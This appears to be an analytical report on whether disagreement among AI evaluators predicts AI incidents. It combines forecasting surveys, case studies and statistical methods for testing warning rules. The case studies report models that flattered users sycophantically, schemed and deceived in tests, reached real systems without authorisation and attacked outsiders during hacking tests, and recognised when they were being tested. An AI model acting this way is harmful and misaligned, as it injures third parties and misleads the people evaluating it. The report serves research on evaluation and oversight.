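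Opinion about harm moved much less. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, and the median answer to the main question was 5% both times. ChatGPT's arrival moved the forecast dates more than a decade earlier but left researchers about as divided over the danger. That division looks like a lasting difference in outlook rather than a leading or lagging signal. The evidence is thin, though, because the combined dates don't show how far apart individual researchers were, and the second survey had several times as many respondents as the first.

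The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a cleaner comparison, since it can follow the same people. In its first survey, in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, participants forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers:

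| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters and experts both became more convinced that AI would be transformative. Superforecasters moved about twice as far, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. It would have been a mistake to take the narrower gap as reassurance.

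Individual forecasts also changed more than the small average changes suggest. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. They had access to the same public news over those nine months, so either they interpreted it differently or many of the answers were loose guesses to begin with. A single repetition can't distinguish between these explanations.

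In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This range shows how uncertain a typical expert was, not how much the experts disagreed. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. Both groups answered before that autumn's proofs.

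### Two forecasts from November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

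The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. He saw about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

If 50% is taken as the middle of the project's range, its odds are four times Erdil's, even though his deadline is a year later. Part of the gap exists because Erdil was forecasting only one route to such AI, a runaway process of self-improvement, and he would presumably give a higher figure if any route counted. Private evidence is unlikely to explain the rest, because both sides had seen that autumn's proofs and the public estimates of how fast the companies were moving. They disagree about how far AI can advance through research ability alone.

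The spread also depends heavily on whose forecasts are compared. Erdil was the cautious voice in that debate, but his median of 2040 is ten years earlier than the date the panel's median expert gave in spring for a roughly similar event. The project's contributors agree closely with one another, but they work together on the same evidence.

Part of this disagreement will be settled by the end of 2027, but the outcome will show how capable AI has become, not whether it has hurt anyone.

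### Forecasts of harm

The panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered harm directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall probability of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Participants most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks.

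Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this smaller kind of disaster, though in 2022 they had been much less worried about extinction. The membership of the groups had changed since then, but that need not explain the reversal. Someone can expect accidents with dozens of deaths and still think that institutions would respond long before billions of people were at risk.

Participants also gave the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. They did so for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030, and the median expert's answers were:

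| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The old gap between superforecasters and AI experts may have come mostly from disagreement about how fast AI would advance. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at about 2%, close to the figure in the slow column, and the median AI expert put it at 12%, close to the figure in the rapid column. The match could easily be a coincidence, since different people answered in different years. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about the effects of rapid progress, and much less about its likelihood, which counts against this explanation. A joint project between worried and unworried forecasters has since examined the question more directly.

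The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the tenth survey, from June and July 2026, the median expert expected the rapid scenario to raise growth in advanced economies to 5% a year by 2050 and American life expectancy to 95 by 2100. The higher risk forecasts in that scenario therefore don't reflect general pessimism about fast progress.

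In answering the ninth survey's question about catastrophe, some participants thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a serious incident could make the largest harms less likely. The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released, but it would have counted if the question had been worded slightly more loosely.

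Almost none of these forecasts can be checked yet, which is the main difficulty in judging whether disagreement is an early sign of harm. The tournament's 38 resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI progress, but not harm from AI. The panel first asked its main harm questions in 2026, so there is no earlier spread of answers to compare with, and most of the deadlines are decades away. The newest large survey about harm, the Delphi study that MIT summarises, reports average probabilities for 2030, some of which nobody will be able to check.

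A forecast of cybercrime losses comes closest to an early test. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2026 total will be known long before the catastrophe forecasts resolve, but it will include crimes committed without AI, and no one will know until 2030 which of the two forecasts to score.

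## What evaluators said before and after AI incidents

Few AI releases have both dated judgments from evaluators and a dated incident to compare them with. Those cases can show whether anyone recorded disagreement among evaluators beforehand, what it was about, and whether it was related to what later went wrong. There are too few of them to establish how often disagreement precedes harm.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

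In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's reviewers thought of the update. It generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who talk to each new model worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly raised *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them, and the release process had no test for it.

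OpenAI relied on its measurements over a few people's impressions and began the launch on 24 April. Within days it was clear that the model was reinforcing users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists examples that users reported, including a reply that endorsed someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

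The public learned of the testers' doubts only on 2 May, from OpenAI. The company has not published the testers' notes, so outsiders can't check how many had doubts, when they raised them or how strongly. Georgetown Law lists as an open question what OpenAI's internal messages and reports show about its knowledge of the risk. OpenAI's account is fairly credible because the company admits in it that launching was the wrong decision. Still, a company explaining a failure has some reason to show that its experts had noticed something.

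If the account is accurate, the disagreement was a leading signal, though only just before the launch. The user trials measured whether people liked the model, while the testers judged whether it behaved as it should. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and the trials measured success with the same kind of rating, so a model trained partly to win approval would naturally do well in them. The good trial results were therefore weak evidence against the testers' judgment, and a reviewer could have worked that out before the launch.

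OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Nobody has published what the testers thought of the updates other than April's. If they usually found something slightly off, their doubts about the April update were weak evidence of a problem.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025, and warnings that work

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, either internally or publicly, because of how often it schemed and deceived in Apollo's tests. Anthropic included this advice in the system card, the test report it published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic's own testers had seen similar problems in early versions, and the company attributed much of the behaviour to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It trained the model further and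 released a later version, which it considered much improved.

Apollo gave this advice before the release, but it became public only on release day. Anthropic and Apollo broadly agreed about the early version, so there was little disagreement to measure. Anthropic never released that version, so no outcome can show whether the advice was right. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in October 2025 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low but not negligible. That argument concerned the released models, so it isn't evidence of what the early version would have done.

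When a developer acts on a warning and prevents an incident, it also removes the evidence that the warning was right. Suppose evaluators warn about 20 models out of 100. If developers ignored every warning, 10 of those 20 models would cause an incident, and so would 4 of the other 80. The warnings would be informative, because 50% of the models with warnings would cause an incident, compared with 5% of the rest. If developers instead acted on every warning and made 9 of the 10 dangerous models safe, only 1 of the 20 models with warnings would cause an incident, which is also 5%. A researcher who saw only the outcomes would conclude that the warnings were worthless, although they had prevented 9 of 14 incidents.

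The same problem makes mistaken warnings hard to detect. If Apollo had been wrong about the early version, the release of the retrained model would have looked the same. Studying only the warnings that developers ignored only partly solves this, since developers presumably ignore the ones they find least convincing.

A better approach is to test a worrying model where it can't hurt anyone. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a test on a model that was about to be released. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Running the same kind of test on a version that was withdrawn because of a warning could show what the withdrawal prevented.

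The method's weakness is that models can notice the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might have behaved differently if it had believed they were real.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

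Outsiders' reactions to Claude Mythos Preview varied widely. IAPS's policy briefing, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, describes the model and the general trend in AI hacking as a national security risk that requires urgent action. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* took a middle position. The institute found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks but, as Quinn reported for the news site Digit, couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

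The disagreement was wide, and people recorded it soon after the announcement. In June, Epoch AI compared the claims with all the public evidence it could find (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The two intervals overlap, so the gap between the models is less certain than the central estimates suggest.

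Much of the dispute came from evaluators judging different things. Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview and had launched without causing a catastrophe. But some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

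Hacking also takes two skills, finding a flaw and exploiting it. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but was unsure how much better it was at finding them. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase may be weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it appears, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

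Epoch AI mentions no real attack carried out with Mythos Preview up to 11 June. Evaluators disagreed sharply, but no known incident followed in those two months, so their disagreement neither led nor lagged one. That doesn't make it simply a false alarm, because Anthropic had restricted access as a precaution and few people could misuse the model.

The April dispute was about how much damage people could do with the model. In late July, in a serious incident involving a successor, Claude Mythos 5, a model attacked outsiders without anyone asking it to. The dispute may look like an early warning in hindsight, but an evaluator could have been right about misuse without having any opinion on whether a model would attack unprompted.

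### Four incidents in Anthropic's own tests

Some incidents followed agreement among evaluators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during hacking tests built by the same partner company. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

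Anthropic and its partner had evidently both assumed that the tests were isolated. Unusually, this assumption was written down before the incidents, in the instructions to the model. It was a judgment about a safeguard rather than the model itself, but it was the one that mattered. Checking the network connection would have given warning, but measuring how much the two companies' opinions differed would not have, because both had made the same mistake.

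For one of the four incidents, whether the disagreement came first depends on which date a researcher uses. The incident took place in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until August, while collecting test records to share with METR. In March, METR had questioned whether Anthropic's sabotage tests of Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough. This disagreement came about two months after the incident but five months before its discovery, so dating the incident to August makes the disagreement look like an early warning. METR was not responding to the incident, which nobody had noticed yet. A study of incidents should therefore record both dates and use the date of the event to decide what came first.

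### The UK AI Security Institute's test, July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to tamper with a real software project and deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer stopped the attempt, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began.

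Evaluators don't seem to have disagreed beforehand about whether the test was safe. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it describes as common practice among evaluators. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It was surprised by the extent and severity of the behaviour. The institute gave this account only after the incident, so the account is weaker evidence of prior agreement than the written instructions in Anthropic's tests.

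The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* had warned more generally that testing before deployment should not be the main safeguard. It points out that Anthropic saw Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only after employees began using the model, and that long tasks on networked systems had been hard to test in a short time. This comes close to describing what went wrong in July, but it drew on Anthropic's own admission, so it shows a shared worry rather than a disagreement. It also concerned a different model and did not mention outside tests as the likely place for an incident.

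The institute was unsure at first how to interpret what had happened. In August it acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first response, in which the company emphasised the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

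*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic published the new rating on 14 August, about two weeks after the incident, though the incident was not necessarily the reason for it.

In October the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations, though they had worked closely together and a few researchers on each side had read the full transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of 9 runs out of 43. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both bodies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better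 training or because they more often realised they were being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out the institute's investigation, gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for the later Claude Opus 5 and zero for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this far more often. The researchers therefore say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, a more cautious position than XenoSpectrum's summary suggests.

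A made-up example shows why the question is hard to settle. Suppose one model recognises the test in 80% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 5% of the rest, which is 1% of all runs. A second model never recognises the test and also attacks in 1% of runs. Their test results are identical, but the first model would attack five times as often as the second in real work that neither mistakes for a test.

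The recorded disagreement came after the incident, so it was a lagging signal. The evaluators seem to have interpreted the same event differently, since both sides had the transcripts. But Järviniemi and colleagues also note that they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the models, so private evidence may explain part of the difference. The two bodies agreed about most of what happened, and both concluded that Mythos 5 had behaved worse than any other model they tested. An official who heard only that they disagreed could easily miss that shared conclusion.

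### Anthropic's research speed, August to November 2026

The dispute between METR and Anthropic over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best case to follow, because both published their judgments before the outcome was known. Anthropic claimed in August that the speedup was less than double, and METR published its challenge on 5 November. METR estimates that the speedup is roughly double, and Mowshowitz gives the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times.

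Since that range extends well above and below 2, METR's evidence could not show for certain whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of 2. The baselines also differ. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. According to Cotra, the company's threshold compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and also requires that AI could plausibly be the cause. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which AP (2026) simplified to about twice as fast as a year ago. Evaluators using different baselines could give different answers without disagreeing about any fact.

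Anthropic has since revised its position, saying in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The disagreement therefore came before a revision, which supports the claim that disagreement is a leading signal of revisions. It is not yet evidence that disagreement is a leading signal of harm, and neither METR nor Anthropic published a probability that faster research would lead to a particular incident.

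METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. So later readers will know what METR concluded and when, but will have trouble judging whether it had good reasons or was lucky.

If an Anthropic model causes serious harm in 2027, people will probably cite METR's finding as the warning everyone should have heeded. That would be fair only if the faster research contributed to the harm, for example because a model went into use before anyone had tested its safeguards properly. A year without serious harm would be some evidence against the warning, unless Anthropic had slowed down or added protections in response. People can learn more from this case if they write down now which events would count for or against the warning.

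### Why cases picked afterwards overstate prediction

People who start with an incident and look back for warnings will usually find some. Suppose that 20 of 200 releases lead to an incident, and that testers write down a serious doubt about half of all releases, with no skill at picking the dangerous ones. Documented warnings would then exist for 10 of the 20 incidents and 90 of the 180 harmless releases. An article about the 10 ignored warnings could be very persuasive, even though a written doubt is followed by an incident only 10% of the time, the same as the base rate.

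The distortion grows because people search harder after something goes wrong. In the same example, suppose investigators uncover nine of the ten doubts that preceded incidents, while only 18 of the 90 other doubts ever become public. A third of the 27 publicly known doubts preceded an incident, compared with 11 of the 173 releases with no publicly known doubt, or about 6%. Releases with a known doubt now appear about five times as likely to lead to an incident, although the testers could not predict incidents.

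Vague doubts make it even easier to find a warning after an incident. If testers make five critical comments about a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of resembling whatever later goes wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. OpenAI's testers complained about GPT-4o's tone and style. Their complaints fit sycophancy quite well, but they would also have fitted a model that turned out to be rude, cold or long-winded.

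Of the cases here, GPT-4o is the most vulnerable to these problems, because OpenAI described its testers' doubts to explain a failed launch. Companies have little reason to publish doubts about launches that then go well. The arguments about Mythos Preview and Anthropic's research speed are better evidence, because the people involved stated their positions publicly without knowing the outcome.

The list of incidents is uneven for the same reason. Anthropic found the January incident only because it was investigating others, and it then searched about 481 million transcripts for more. A developer that had never looked would have had fewer incidents on record. To avoid these biases, a researcher has to start from a list of releases, including those with no known incidents, and classify what evaluators said about each before looking up what happened.

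The table gives the timing of the spread in each case as far as the public record allows.

| Case | Judgments beforehand | Recorded before the event? | What followed | Timing of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good test scores and user trials, but some testers uneasy | Only by the company's later account | Sycophantic behaviour and a rollback within days | Led, if the account is accurate |
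| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo advised against deploying an early version, and Anthropic saw similar problems | Yes, but published on release day | Anthropic retrained the model before release | Neither, since the evaluators largely agreed and no outcome can test the warning |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Sharp public disagreement about its hacking ability | Yes | No real attack mentioned in Epoch AI's review to 11 June | Neither, with access restricted |
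| Anthropic's own hacking tests, including January 2026 | Anthropic and its partner assumed there was no internet access | Yes, in the instructions to the model | Unauthorised access to real systems in four cases | Neither, since agreement came first |
| UK AISI test, July 2026 | Settings were common practice, with no known dispute | Only by the institute's later account | Attempted attacks on outsiders, then different explanations in October | Lagged |
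| Anthropic's research speed, from August 2026 | Anthropic reported less than double, METR about double | Yes | Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold | Led a revision, with any harm still unknown |

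## Testing a warning rule and deciding what to do

A warning rule specifies what to do when evaluators disagree by more than a set amount, for example delaying a release for two weeks whenever the standard deviation of their estimates exceeds 10 percentage points. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on AI releases. The statistics are fairly simple, but researchers would have to collect the estimates before anything goes wrong. Public incident records also contain dating errors large enough to make a lagging signal look like a leading one.

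### A test in five steps

1. List every release, including those with no known incident, and save each evaluator's judgment as first published.
2. Date each incident by when the harm occurred, not by when someone reported it.
3. Correlate the spread with incidents at several leads and lags.
4. Add the average judgment as a control.
5. Fix the rule, then check it on later releases.

Researchers should save evaluators' original judgments, because evaluators change their minds and a summary written after an incident may leave out the people who were wrong. They should also save a dated copy of the incident data, since the AI Incident Database keeps updating its counts, even for past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025). Each record needs the exact model version, because a product can change substantially while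 keeping its name (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026).

A researcher can look for leads and lags by correlating the spread in each month with incidents in the same month and in earlier and later months. Suppose the correlation is 0.05 with incidents three months earlier, 0.10 with incidents in the same month and 0.40 with incidents two months later. The spread then leads by about two months. If the highest correlation were with earlier incidents, the spread would lag. This method only works if evaluators answer every month, including months with few or no incidents.

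Testing many leads and lags raises the chance of a false positive. Monthly steps from six months before to six months after give 13 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The researcher should therefore name the expected lead before running the tests.

One way to control for the average estimate *m* is to fit a regression in which the log-odds of an incident depend on both *m* and the spread *s*. The harm claim requires a positive weight on *s* in this regression. A rougher method is to compare releases with similar average estimates, say between 10% and 15%, and check whether those with a wide spread had more incidents. Both methods should also adjust for how many people use each model, since heavier use creates more chances for harm.

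The test also needs to control for date, because any two things that grow over time will seem related. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest existing test, although it concerns companies' written warnings, not evaluators' disagreement. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that companies must make to American investors. The company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident in 44.8% of cases, only afterwards in 5.2%, and never in 50%.

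Those figures are weak evidence that warnings, when given, usually come first, because almost half of the matches that the researchers checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI, which would have preceded almost any incident. Disclosure also rose everywhere at once after the release of ChatGPT. The share of companies disclosing any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026, and only 6% of new disclosures followed a similar incident at the same company within the past year. Comparing releases from the same quarter would guard against mistaking such a general trend for foresight.

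The last step is necessary because a threshold always looks good on the cases used to choose it. If a researcher picks 10 points because that threshold best sorts the 2025 and 2026 releases, only the 2027 releases can show whether it works.

### Late and missing incident reports

The AI Incident Database asks its editors to use the date of the harmful event. If they can't establish it, they can use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report, and finally the publication date of the main source, according to Atherton and McGregor's guide. These dates can be months or years apart. The database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a chart of the delays called "Reporting Lag".

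Allmendinger and colleagues combined that database with two others and found a start date for the harm in only 4,276 of 9,001 incidents. When they knew both dates, the database's date for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began. The gap was 5 days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter. If the delay is 117 days and disagreement began a month after the harm, a researcher who uses the database's date will conclude that the disagreement came almost three months before it. In the disclosure study, the same mistake would have made it look as if the company had warned in advance of 106 incidents, about a tenth of those with a known start date.

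No single correction for reporting delay will work, because delays differ by type of incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving vehicles, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. The gap is partly due to comparing a mean with a median, since the paper's fitted delay curve for vehicles implies a median of only about 17 days. A few very late reports can therefore distort a test even if most arrive promptly. It seems best to run the test first on incidents with a firm date, then see whether adding the others changes the result.

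The OECD's monitor is faster but can count the same event twice. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software searches the news every day for events from one to four days earlier. It is likely to file any later article about the same event as a separate one. A lawsuit a year after an accident could enter the data as a second incident. If evaluators had argued about the accident in between, their argument would seem to have predicted the second incident.

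Many incidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages, from someone detecting the harm to the database accepting the report. If 70% of incidents got through each stage, only about 12% would get through all six. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that even among incidents in the news, only a very small fraction reach the AI Incident Database. The number recorded also depends on how much work the database's contributors do. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the database's drop in reports in 2022 to data collection rather than a real decline.

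California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.123 between the monthly counts. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair because the state's reports include minor collisions that no journalist would cover. Still, a warning rule could predict real collisions well but appear useless when tested against news reports.

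Mandatory reports would be a better basis for a test, but European and Californian law requires companies to report only the most serious AI incidents, according to TIME. The European reports also go to the authorities, not the public, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Until researchers can use such reports, they could restrict the test to harms so serious that someone would probably report them whether or not evaluators had disagreed about the model.

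### How useful a fairly good rule would be

Suppose that 5 of 100 releases lead to a serious incident. A rule based on the spread flags 60% of those 5 and 20% of the other 95:

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| No alarm | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

After an alarm, the probability of an incident is 3 in 22, or about 14%, compared with a base rate of 5%. Without an alarm, it is 2.6%. The rule is informative, but about six in seven of its alarms are false.

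A researcher who observed these results couldn't be confident that the rule worked, because a rule that picked 22 releases at random would catch at least three of the five incidents about 7% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, three hits in five are compatible with a true hit rate (the share of incidents the rule would flag in the long run) anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, the rule would still catch three or more of five incidents about 3% of the time, and if it were 95%, the rule would catch three or fewer about 2% of the time.

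At the bottom of that range, the rule would flag dangerous releases less often than harmless ones, so an alarm would lower the probability of an incident to just under 4%. At the top, an alarm would raise it to 20%. Estimating a hit rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points would take roughly 92 incidents, or more than 1,800 releases at this base rate.

Whether to use the rule anyway depends on costs. Suppose an incident costs $100 million, and that responding to a release with extra tests and a short delay halves its chance of causing one. The table shows the expected benefit for all 100 releases, in millions of dollars, compared with doing nothing:

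| Cost of each response | Respond to the 22 alarms | Respond to all 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | +139 | +200 |
| $2 million | +106 | +50 |
| $5 million | +40 | −250 |
| $10 million | −70 | −750 |

The rule is the best choice when a response costs between about $1.3 million and $6.8 million. If the response is cheaper, it is better to use it on every release, because releases without an alarm still carry some risk. If it is more expensive, responding to the 19 false alarms costs more than the 3 true ones save. For incidents that cost $1 billion, the range is $13 million to $68 million, so even a weak rule can justify an expensive response when the harm is large.

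These results assume the 60% hit rate. If the true rate is 15%, responding only to alarms is never the best policy, whatever a response costs. An official should repeat the calculation for a rule that flags the 22 releases with the highest *average* estimates. If that rule catches four of the five incidents, it is the better alarm.

### Responding to an alarm

When most alarms are false, an alarm is a reason to investigate, not to cancel the release. Investigators should first check whether the evaluators answered the same question about the same version of the model. If the evaluators disagree about standards, whoever is responsible for the release has to choose the standard. If they disagree about facts, they should each record an independent judgment and then share their evidence.

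If a gap remains, the most useful next step is a test on which they expect different results. Suppose evaluator A puts the chance of an incident at 30% and evaluator B at 5%. They consider running the model in an isolated copy of a company's network to see whether it attacks outsiders, and write down what they expect:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model attacks in the test | 60% | 10% |
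| Chance of an incident if it does | 45% | 32% |
| Chance of an incident if it doesn't | 7.5% | 2% |

The two evaluators are now 25 points apart. The gap will shrink to 13 points if the model attacks and to 5.5 if it doesn't, so the test is worth running. A test that both expected the model to pass would probably not change their estimates. Writing the numbers down beforehand makes it harder for either evaluator to explain away an unwelcome result.

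Afterwards, someone should ask each evaluator again separately and keep both sets of answers. Agreement alone doesn't show success, since everyone's answer may have moved to 40%.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a long version of this response that the Forecasting Research Institute tried in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

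The project took eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, most of which would resolve by 2030.

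The forecasts hardly converged:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The discussions accounted for little of even the small change in forecasts. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave the public and political response to AI risk as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to take notice. Among the sceptics, excluding one who corrected a typing error, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

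Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. One was that participants hadn't engaged enough or hadn't understood each other, as some critics said of the institute's 2022 tournament. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because participants put in many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well.

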